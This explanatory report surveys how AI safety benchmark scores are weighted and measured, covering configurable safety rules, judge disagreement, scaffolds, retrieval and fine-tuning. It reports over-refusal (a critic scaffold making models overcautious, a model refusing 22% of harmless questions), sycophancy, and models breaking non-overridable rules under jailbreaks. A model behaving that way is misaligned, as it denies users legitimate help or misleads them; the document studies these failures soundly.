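The people who set a common standard may not represent the people it affects. Anyone could join the working group that developed AILuminate, but most of its members were researchers and engineers. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks reflect their creators' priorities, and that the best-known ones come mostly from elite Western institutions. Once developers and regulators rely on such a benchmark, its flaws become hard to correct.

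Equal weights don't solve this. Qin and colleagues report separate results for robots but also offer an overall score with equal default weights, which they call neutral. Equal weights favour Model B even if a wrong dose does far more damage at the clinic than a hateful remark. Qin and colleagues recommend ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any changes in the order, which would show a buyer when the choice of weights affects the ranking.

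Some settings also need content that a common rule would forbid. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of game developers who write violent scenes and managers who train staff to recognise harassment. Local rules can also be stricter than the common one. One of the paper's test cases is a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that does not want alcohol in its books.

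Deployers who choose their own weights still have to justify them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a deployer who applies new weights is using the test for a new purpose, not correcting the old score, and that this new use needs its own validation.

### Adapting a model's safety rules

Zhang and colleagues' framework, CoSA, lets a customer change a model's safety rules without retraining it. The provider first trains the model to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what a particular setting allows. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at a game company, then writes a config. In one example, a game company's config allows bloody fights but not severed limbs. The provider reviews the config, makes any necessary changes and adds it to the model's standing instructions. The company's users get the adapted model but aren't authorised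 to change its config.

Zhang and colleagues generated about 122,000 pairs of responses and trained the model to prefer the better one in each. A response got a penalty of 0.1 for each kind of risk it contained that the config allowed, 3 for each kind that the config did not allow, and 1 for failing to address the request. The model therefore learned to prefer an allowed answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a forbidden answer.

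The penalties are the same for every kind of harm. A config determines which responses count as failures but not how bad each failure is, so it changes a benchmark score's failure rates $f_k$ rather than its weights $w_k$. A clinic could use a config to let a model discuss drug doses, but the clinic would still need weights to compare that model with another.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoSA on 200 handwritten prompts for five settings. One person judged all the responses. Of the responses from a small Llama model with CoSA training, 77% were helpful and allowed by its config, and 8% were helpful but forbidden. For a similar model given the config and five examples but no CoSA training, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%.

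A larger, automated test had more mixed results. On configs unlike those in its training, CoSA raised the share of helpful, allowed answers to 42.8%, from 20.2% when the same model was given five examples instead. But the share of helpful, forbidden answers also rose, from 3.0% to 8.0%. Zhang and colleagues' overall score doubled because one helpful, allowed answer cancels out one equally helpful, forbidden answer. If an operator considers a forbidden answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as an allowed one is good, the model without CoSA training is better.

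Four standard safety tests did not detect this. The model averaged 98.7% safe responses on them both before and after training, but they did not include local rules. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) continues this line of work with a training method that scores each response on a graded scale under the local rules instead of labeling it safe or unsafe. The score could in principle reflect how severe a harm is as well as whether the rules permit the response.

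### Common floors with local weights

One compromise is to set common minimum weights for some harms and let deployers choose their own weights above them. The closest test of this idea concerns a model's rules rather than its scores. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model called PACT to check every request against a global policy on harms such as child exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. If a request falls under this policy, the model may only refuse or redirect the user. Otherwise it follows the operator's own policy, which can also include instructions to comply.

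PACT followed local permissions well. On requests that the operator's policy told it to answer, it scored 0.885 on Zhang and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.541 for the best other model. It followed the global policy less reliably. When requests triggered that policy, 99.4% of PACT's responses were safe on Si and colleagues' own test but only 83.3% on Zhang and colleagues' handwritten prompts, though the second figure probably covers only a dozen or so requests. On a public set of jailbreaks, 12.4% of responses were unsafe. The model can therefore break a rule even when operators cannot override it, and a deployer still has to measure how often that happens.

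Deciding which harms belong in the common tier is also hard. Si and colleagues acknowledge grey areas and recommend that organisations audit their local policies. Their global policy treats help with financial fraud as harmful, so the model might refuse to write realistic scam messages for a bank's staff training.

Some systems for choosing models already combine screening with adjustable weights. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots for patients, lets users change the weights on its ratings but advises them to check clinical safety separately before approving a model. Credo AI first screens models for "non-negotiables", then applies weights based on the customer's use. But these non-negotiables mostly concern security, hosting and licensing, so a model could meet them all and still give dangerous advice.

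Common floors with local weights can meet most of the case for common weights and most of the case for local ones, if deployers also publish the failure rates for each category. Anyone could then apply their own weights to compare models, even if deployers used different ones. The floors would cover the gravest harms and harms to outsiders, and people outside the deployment would need a say in setting them. Deployers could still choose weights that flatter a model, but only if the model had met the floors. Fixing the weights before seeing the results would also make this harder.

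The floors should include a limit on over-refusal. They may also have to be stricter for large services, since the same failure rate means far more failures over ten million requests than over a thousand. For the most serious harms, current tests may be too small to confirm that a model meets a strict floor. A model with no failures on AILuminate's 1,000 weapons prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

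Common floors probably wouldn't settle the dispute between the clinic's patients and staff, because they disagree about ordinary medical errors and hateful remarks. The clinic could accept the patients' floor of 5% on medical advice, which only Model A meets, and add a filter for hateful responses. If the filter caught two thirds of them without blocking medical answers, A would score 3.2% by the staff's weights, slightly better than B's 3.3% without a filter. The staff would still prefer B with the same filter, but A would trail it by 1.7 points instead of 5.9.

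## Are benchmark failure rates stable enough to reweight?

In the clinic's comparison, the weights varied while the failure rates stayed fixed. But those rates depend on the prompts, the judge and how the testers ran the models. Changing any of these may change the rates, and new weights can correct for only some of those changes.

Suppose a new judge sets a higher bar for what counts as hate, which halves Model A's failure rate in that category from 10% to 5% and Model B's from 3% to 1.5%. Their rates on medical advice stay at 2% and 6%. With equal weights, A now scores 3.5% and B 3.75%, so A looks safer, although B looked safer under the old judge. The clinic can correct for this by assigning a higher severity to each hate failure that still counts, since these are presumably the worse ones. If it doubles the weight on hate relative to medical advice, B looks safer again, by the same ratio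 as before.

If the new judge instead halves A's rate and leaves B's alone, this correction doesn't work, because a category's weight applies to both models and only one of them needs correcting. In general, reweighting can absorb a change in the test if the change multiplies every model's failure rate in category $k$ by the same factor, $c_k$. Dividing the weight by that factor gives back the old score:

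$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{c_k}\,(c_k f_k) = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

If the factor differs from model to model, the clinic has to measure the rates again.

### Swapping the judges and prompts of five benchmarks

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the prompts from five safety benchmarks and had all five benchmarks' judges assess every response, which produced 25 combinations of prompts and judge. All five benchmarks base their hazard categories on AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree. Four of the models are widely used chat models, three are versions with their refusals deliberately removed, and six are popular fine-tuned models, which have been trained further, often for a field such as finance or medicine.

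The judges disagreed enormously. The table shows their verdicts on the models' responses to one set of prompts, those of a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions.

| Judge taken from | What the judge looks for | Responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any sort of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
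| HEx-PHI | A clear breach of usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A deployer who would think the models hopeless from the top row alone might think them tolerable from the bottom row alone. Khan and Hadfield-Menell leave the ForbiddenQuestions judge out when they rank models because it flags nearly everything regardless of the prompts.

Changing the judge moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The rate's median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across judges with the prompts fixed, and 9.9 points across sets of prompts with the judge fixed. But the spread across judges was larger for only 8 of the 13 models, and the gap was narrower for the standard chat models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small.

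Failure rates were steadier under some benchmark designs than others. Rates from JailbreakBench's judge, which requires specific harmful details, varied by only 5.6 points between sets of prompts, while those from StrongREJECT's judge varied by 14.2. The judges disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, by 19.7 points. HarmEval selected prompts for toxic wording, and such prompts often draw responses that neither clearly refuse nor clearly help. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench chose requests that a model can answer specifically, and the judges differed by about 11 points on those.

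The judges ranked the models in different orders, though mostly in the middle. If they had differed only in strictness, the order would have stayed the same, and new weights could have corrected for much of the difference. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. The least stable ranks were those of models that a bank or a hospital might well consider. A finance model from WiroAI moved nine places depending on the prompts and judge, while another finance model and Meditron3, a medical model, each moved six.

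### Do benchmarks agree on what a category means?

If "fraud" means the same thing on two benchmarks, ranking models by their fraud failures should give about the same order on both. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.842.

Some of that agreement would exist even if each benchmark meant something different by fraud, because a model that is unsafe in one category tends to be unsafe in the others. The researchers therefore used a comparison that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. They also calculated how well the fraud ranking on one benchmark matched that benchmark's rankings for other categories, such as malware, and the average was 0.813. Fraud passes the test because its rankings matched better across benchmarks,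 at 0.842. If that figure had been below 0.813, knowing the category would have been less useful for predicting a model's rank than knowing the benchmark.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
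| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

The categories that passed did so by margins too small to mean much. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95, so fraud's margin of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Privacy fell short by more than ten times that amount, which is harder to attribute to chance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the whole analysis exploratory. They matched categories by name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may cover quite different things.

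They also read the prompts on which judges disagreed most. One kind is about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. Some judges count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others count only step-by-step instructions. Another kind is about how one might react to the secret collection of somebody's travel history, and judges differ on whether merely discussing this is harmful. Prompts about fraud and malware are less open to such disputes.

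This is a problem for a bank that puts most of its weight on privacy, because the choice of benchmark matters most in that category. The clinic has a similar problem with the hate category. Medical advice was not among the ten categories.

The correlations of about 0.8 between categories also limit what reweighting can achieve. If models rank in nearly the same order in every category, new weights will seldom change which one looks safer. The models without refusals probably inflate these correlations, since at least two of them ranked near the bottom throughout. Among the models a bank would consider, rankings probably differ more between categories, which makes reweighting more useful, but the benchmarks probably agree less with each other.

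Some judges flag very few responses in an entire category. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran three well-known safety filters on the same set of responses from five open models to harmful questions. The table shows the percentage each filter flagged.

| Category | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
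| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All categories | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The overall rates are fairly close, so a bank would not notice the problem from them. ShieldGemma has policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual content, but none on fraud, and it flagged about one in 400 responses to the fraud questions. If a bank gave fraud a very large weight to compensate, its score would depend on a single flagged response.

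### Models inside larger systems

Companies usually put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits tasks, adds steps or combines several calls to the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores, using six leading models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models answered 2,617 questions directly and through each of three scaffolds. After removing faulty records, Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses.

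The questions came from four benchmarks, which tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and poor judgment about what to refuse. These failings are milder than most of AILuminate's hazards, so the results may not extend to hazards such as weapons.

The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer each separately, and combines the results. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of safe responses compared with calling the model directly.

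| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All questions | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to count effects within two points of zero as negligible. The average effects of ReAct and multi-agent are that small, but the multi-agent average combines a large loss on bias with gains elsewhere. Some passages in the bias test state who did something, and "unknown" is the right answer only for those that don't. With a critic, the models' accuracy on passages that gave the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up experiment, instructions to look hard for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers to such passages from 9.4% to 31.6%. The critic seems to have made the models too cautious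 rather than more biased.

Map-reduce lowered the pooled share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. Much of this drop may be due to the test rather than the models. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split them up, the answer options rarely reached the calls that handled the sub-questions. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. A company whose users never send multiple-choice questions might therefore see a smaller or different effect.

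Averages also hide opposite changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, the average under map-reduce hardly moved.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Opus dropped from first place to third, and Llama 4 nearly caught up with it. No common factor converts the direct column into the map-reduce column, so reweighting the direct results would not help a deployer who planned to use map-reduce. Gringras had used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, and so repeated the main analysis without that model. The overall map-reduce effect was then −5.6 points.

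### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

The form of a question affected the results at least as much as most scaffolds did. In a separate experiment, five of the models answered the same 160 safety questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on social bias, from 79.3% to 85.0% on misconceptions, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On a test of general knowledge, it lowered the share of correct answers by 9.2 points, so open-ended questions are not easier in general.

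Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since software compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while an AI judge assessed the open-ended ones. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 57.1% to 42.1% with answer options, but Opus beat GPT-5.2 75.0% to 60.0% without them. A judge that was slightly too lenient with every model could not explain that reversal. Chatbot users normally ask open-ended questions, so the second result is probably the better guide for most products.

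The method used to score refusals can easily change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword, and the results agreed poorly with those of the AI judge that Gringras later used. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### How reliable is an overall score?

Gringras also estimated how well a model's average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds would predict its position on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same sort. The generalizability coefficient, $G$, answers this with a number between 0 and 1:

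$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is how much the models' long-run averages differ, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is how much their relative positions depend on the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in this study. The average ranks the models perfectly if $G$ is 1 and is useless for ranking them if $G$ is 0.

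The estimated reliability of the average score was 0.251. The reported variance implies that the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error. However, the 95% interval for reliability ran from 0 to 0.879, so five models were too few to determine whether the average is useless or very reliable. Leaving out sycophancy raised the estimate to 0.58, but the interval still ran from 0 to 0.87. Gringras concludes that a single overall score should not decide whether to deploy a model. That seems right because the score's reliability is unknown, though the study did not show that it is low.

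Even a low $G$ would not necessarily count against reweighting. The largest part of the error came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. Those benchmarks test different things, so a deployer who cares about only one of them would want to know about these differences and could use weights to take them into account. Changes between scaffolds are a bigger problem, because a deployer can't work out a scaffolded model's failure rates by reweighting the bare model's results.

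The variation in individual responses follows a similar pattern. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of it and the scaffold only 0.5%. Most of the 15.1% reflects some tests being harder for every model, which does little to distort comparisons between models. Differences in how particular models perform on particular benchmarks explain 1.9%, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by some models being safer overall.

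### Adding a company's documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each question and passes them to a chatbot. One might expect this to make the chatbot safer, since it can then rely on trusted text.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models gave many more unsafe responses with the paragraphs. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, about thirty times its old level. Judging from the paper's figures, the rate rose to about three and a half times its old level for GPT-4o, not quite doubled for one Mistral model, and hardly changed for Zephyr, which was already very unsafe. Because the change varies so much between models, a deployer can't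 apply the same correction to all their failure rates.

The mix of harms changed as well. Llama 3 8B failed in 7 of 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. For the other nine categories, reweighting the original results would still have given a failure rate of zero. The documents were mostly harmless, since only 5.3% of the sets contained an answer to the harmful question. Even with safe documents, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time. In one example, a model turned an article about how police track cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit.

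Adding documents mostly preserved the models' safety ranking, and An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found an exception when they controlled exactly which documents each model saw, using questions adapted from AILuminate's hazard categories. Phi-4 was safest with or without documents. But Qwen 2.5 7B fell from third safest of five to least safe, both when one of the documents contained the answer and when the documents were on the same topic but did not contain it.

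The two studies got different results for harmless documents. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, three of the five models returned to about their original failure rate, or below it, when the documents were relevant but lacked the answer. All five were at their safest with unrelated documents, partly because they responded that the documents did not contain the information. That safety would disappear if someone added a document that did contain it. The studies used different models, judges and questions, so it is unclear why their results differ. A bank whose documents cover only mortgages may see less change than a company that searches Wikipedia, but it can't assume this for every model.

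### Fine-tuning for a speciality

Companies also fine-tune models on their own material, which can weaken safety training even if the material is harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 models refused fewer harmful requests after such training, with refusal rates falling by up to 64.5 percentage points. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that after models were trained on 5,000 customer-service messages about bookings, their average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal details. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up had surprisingly large effects on safety results.

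It is hard to predict whether medical training will make a model more or less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.60 for safety and a medical version of it scored 4.50. The drop was even greater for the larger version of the model. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical training made the UltraMedical models safer and Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. A clinic therefore can't estimate a medical model's failure rates by applying a standard adjustment to the general model's rates. According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), general safety training doesn't guarantee good results on dangerous medical questions either.

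Whether a model has become safer can also depend on the benchmark. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including medical and legal ones, and found that they often improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained on school mathematics, it gave fewer harmful responses than before on one benchmark and more on another, even though the same judge scored both.

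They also found that judges can label nonsense as harmful. When they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained this way often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge flagged many of those letters as unsafe. When they trained the same Qwen model on yes/no questions instead, the rate was 5.2%.

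Human readers can help separate real damage from judge error. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. After training, an automatic judge flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean responses to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%, while the English rate did not detectably change. The Korean rate rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean.

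Three native speakers from outside the team read Korean responses without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. All three found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's, so a company that relied on the judge in Korean would have overestimated the problem. The judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the model's answers to harmless Korean prompts after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model's new style partly affected its ratings. A company that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

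A more basic problem in finance is that general safety tools don't cover many of its risks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg listed types of harmful content specific to financial services and reported that existing filters missed most of it. If a bank used such a filter as the judge, the measured failure rates for those risks would be close to zero however badly the model behaved.

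### Are safety scores just capability scores?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks track a model's general capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed those scores. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test how well models satisfy human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so by this measure these two benchmarks were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

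If two safety categories both mainly reflect capability, moving weight from one to the other will change little. But later studies found a more complicated relationship between capability and safety. A weak model can look safe because it is unhelpful. In An and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 7B seemed to be one of the safest models when given documents, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in those documents. Fine-tuning can make a model look less safe than it is, as when the judge flagged Qwen's single-letter answers.

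Safety and capability also don't always change together. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that changes in safety after training in nine languages were unrelated to changes in general capability. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who compared different models rather than versions of the same model. Among the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, those that used documents better when answering harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is either safer or less safe.

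### Which comparisons can bear new weights?

Reweighting is most defensible when every model was tested in the form the deployer will use, with the same prompts and judge, and when most of the weight is on concrete harms. Fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm are the best candidates, but only weakly supported, because they passed narrowly. For illegal activity, malware and financial advice, Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend using at least two benchmarks.

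A deployer shouldn't give privacy, hate or political campaigning a large weight based on one benchmark unless it has read the judge's rubric and agrees with it. It should also ask its stakeholders how bad a failure is as that rubric defines it. Failures are worse on average under a rubric that requires specific harmful details than under one that requires only an ethical concern, so a severity rating given for one doesn't apply to the other. For the same reason, the deployer shouldn't combine a fraud rate from one benchmark and a privacy rate from another in the same weighted sum.

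The gap between two models also matters. Changing the judge and prompts rarely changed the rankings of the safest and least safe models, so a deployer can have some confidence in a choice between those. For two specialist models in the middle of the ranking, changing the judge could easily affect their order more than any reasonable change in the weights.

A bare model's failure rates are a poor basis for reweighting once someone has fine-tuned the model, connected it to documents or put it in a scaffold that splits up questions. Each of these changes affected some models' rates far more than others', and sometimes in opposite directions. The old rates might still help a deployer decide which models to test first, since connecting models to documents usually preserved their ranking, but the deployer would need new rates before applying its weights.

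## Can the same answer be safe for one user and harmful for another?

Even a failure rate measured on the deployer's own system is an average over everyone who might use it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and it recommends eating a bit less, walking more and weighing themselves once or twice a week. This is sensible advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old who has only recently regained weight after anorexia. The example comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much a user's circumstances change a safety rating.

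### Rating the same answers with and without a profile

The researchers used Reddit posts to generate questions that anyone might ask, and selected 48 of them. Half were about health, such as dieting or drinking, and half were about money, such as paying off debt or buying a house. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without knowing anything about the user.

People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each of eight topics, or 72 in all.

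The judge was o3, an OpenAI model. It first rated each answer for a generic user, considering how likely harm was, how severe it could be and how good the answer's safeguards were. It then gave an overall rating from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Afterwards it rated the same answers for particular user profiles.

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
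|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, it rose slightly, so the general rating was, if anything, too cautious for them.

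The three models ranked in the same order in every column, for both health and finance, so the ratings without profiles would have been enough to pick the best of the three. But those ratings would have misled a company that wanted to know whether any of the models was safe enough for vulnerable clients.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, but they did not validate its ratings against human experts' ratings. The instructions also let the judge rate an answer one point lower than the scoring rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. These adjustments could account for about half of the drop and all of the rise. Without them, the ratings for highly vulnerable users would probably still be about a point below the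 general ones.

One case that Kempermann and colleagues describe in detail also seems less serious than its rating of 2 or 3. A delivery driver with two children, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model tells him to put it in a savings account while he thinks, and then to pay off expensive debts. They object that the debt costs him more than 20% a year while savings earn about 4%. On $3,500, that difference is about $47 a month, so a short delay would do little damage. They also worry, more convincingly, that talk of "CD ladders" and "Roth IRAs" could overwhelm him and make him put off the decision for much longer.

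Judges may also react too little to what they are told. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 model judges altered definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. In a multilingual test, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. They adapted more than twice as well when sorting the same prompts into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The study varied the definition of safety rather than the user, but a judge that keeps applying its usual definition might also give too little weight to a user's profile.

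### The same comparison on real conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied this method to conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 of the health conversations, the user's earlier chats revealed something relevant, such as a chronic illness. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each conversation with and without that history, and a rating of 3 or lower counted as high-risk.

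The history raised the share of high-risk conversations by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. In India, the share rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

This judge could also deduct a point for vulnerability, which is enough to turn a 4 into a high-risk 3. But a one-point deduction can't explain the largest changes. Of the 1,757 conversations that scored 7 without the history, 11.4% scored 3 or below with it. One of the researchers also read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk and found a specific fault in each. That is some evidence that the high-risk ratings were justified, but the researcher checked only ratings made without the history, and the study did not observe whether anyone came to harm.

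The increase varied widely by topic. The high-risk share for fitness and lifestyle advice rose from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. The share for questions about symptoms and existing conditions started higher and rose by only 6 to 16 percentage points. A clinic that relied on the general ratings would rank fitness advice among its lowest concerns, even though many of its patients have conditions that make ordinary exercise or fasting dangerous.

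### Giving the model facts about the user

The models in the first study had no information about the user, but real users often mention something about themselves. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question and had the models answer again.

The researchers chose the facts in two ways. For each topic, ten professionals ranked 14 kinds of fact, such as income, age and health, by how much each mattered for safe advice. Separately, 100 regular chatbot users ranked the same list by how likely they were to mention each one. The researchers combined each set of rankings with a Borda count, which gives a fact more points the higher it is ranked, then orders the facts by their totals.

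Neither ranking closed the gap between the ratings with and without a profile. For highly vulnerable users, the rating with a profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without one. With the professionals' top five facts, Gemini's gap shrank from 1.88 to 0.71 points in finance and from 2.14 to 1.32 in health, so Kempermann and colleagues understate the effect when they describe it as minimal.

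The two rankings gave similar results because their top fives contained mostly the same facts, sharing an average of 4.5 for health topics and 3.75 for finance. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether a model would do better with facts chosen by experts. The experts also disagreed with each other on some topics. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, they scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits.

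A gap may have remained partly because five facts leave out nine others, and because each topic had one fixed list even though the crucial fact varies from person to person. If the girl recovering from anorexia had given only her age, which users ranked first for dieting, the model would have had no information about her illness.

A model can also fail to act on a risk that the user has disclosed. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually mentioned the ulcer, surgery or suicidal thoughts that created the risk. ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content, but it didn't add warnings or refer the user to a professional.

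Finally, the judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study could deduct a point for high vulnerability, no matter how good the answer was. The remaining gap was about a point, so better answers might never have closed it completely.

### Why one weight per category cannot correct for this

A deployer might hope to allow for vulnerable users by raising a category's severity, and so its weight. This doesn't work if the model also fails more often for the people whom a failure hurts most. Suppose that everyone sends the same number of requests in one category, and that users fall into two groups:

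| | Share of users | Failure rate | Severity | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 90% | 2% | 1 | 0.018 |
| Vulnerable users | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.100 |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.8% (average) | 1.9 (average) | 0.118 |

An analyst who multiplies the two averages gets 0.053, less than half of the true figure. The missing term is the covariance of failure and severity, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across users:

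$$\underbrace{E[fs]}_{0.118} = \underbrace{E[f]\,E[s]}_{0.053} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)}_{0.065}$$

The analyst could get the right total by using a severity of about 4.2 instead of 1.9, but the higher value is right only for this model, Model E. For comparison, Model F fails on 3% of requests from both groups.

| | Overall failure rate | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 2.8% | 0.118 |
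| Model F | 3.0% | 0.057 |

Model E has the lower failure rate, so it gets the better score in this category whatever the weight, even though it does about twice as much harm.

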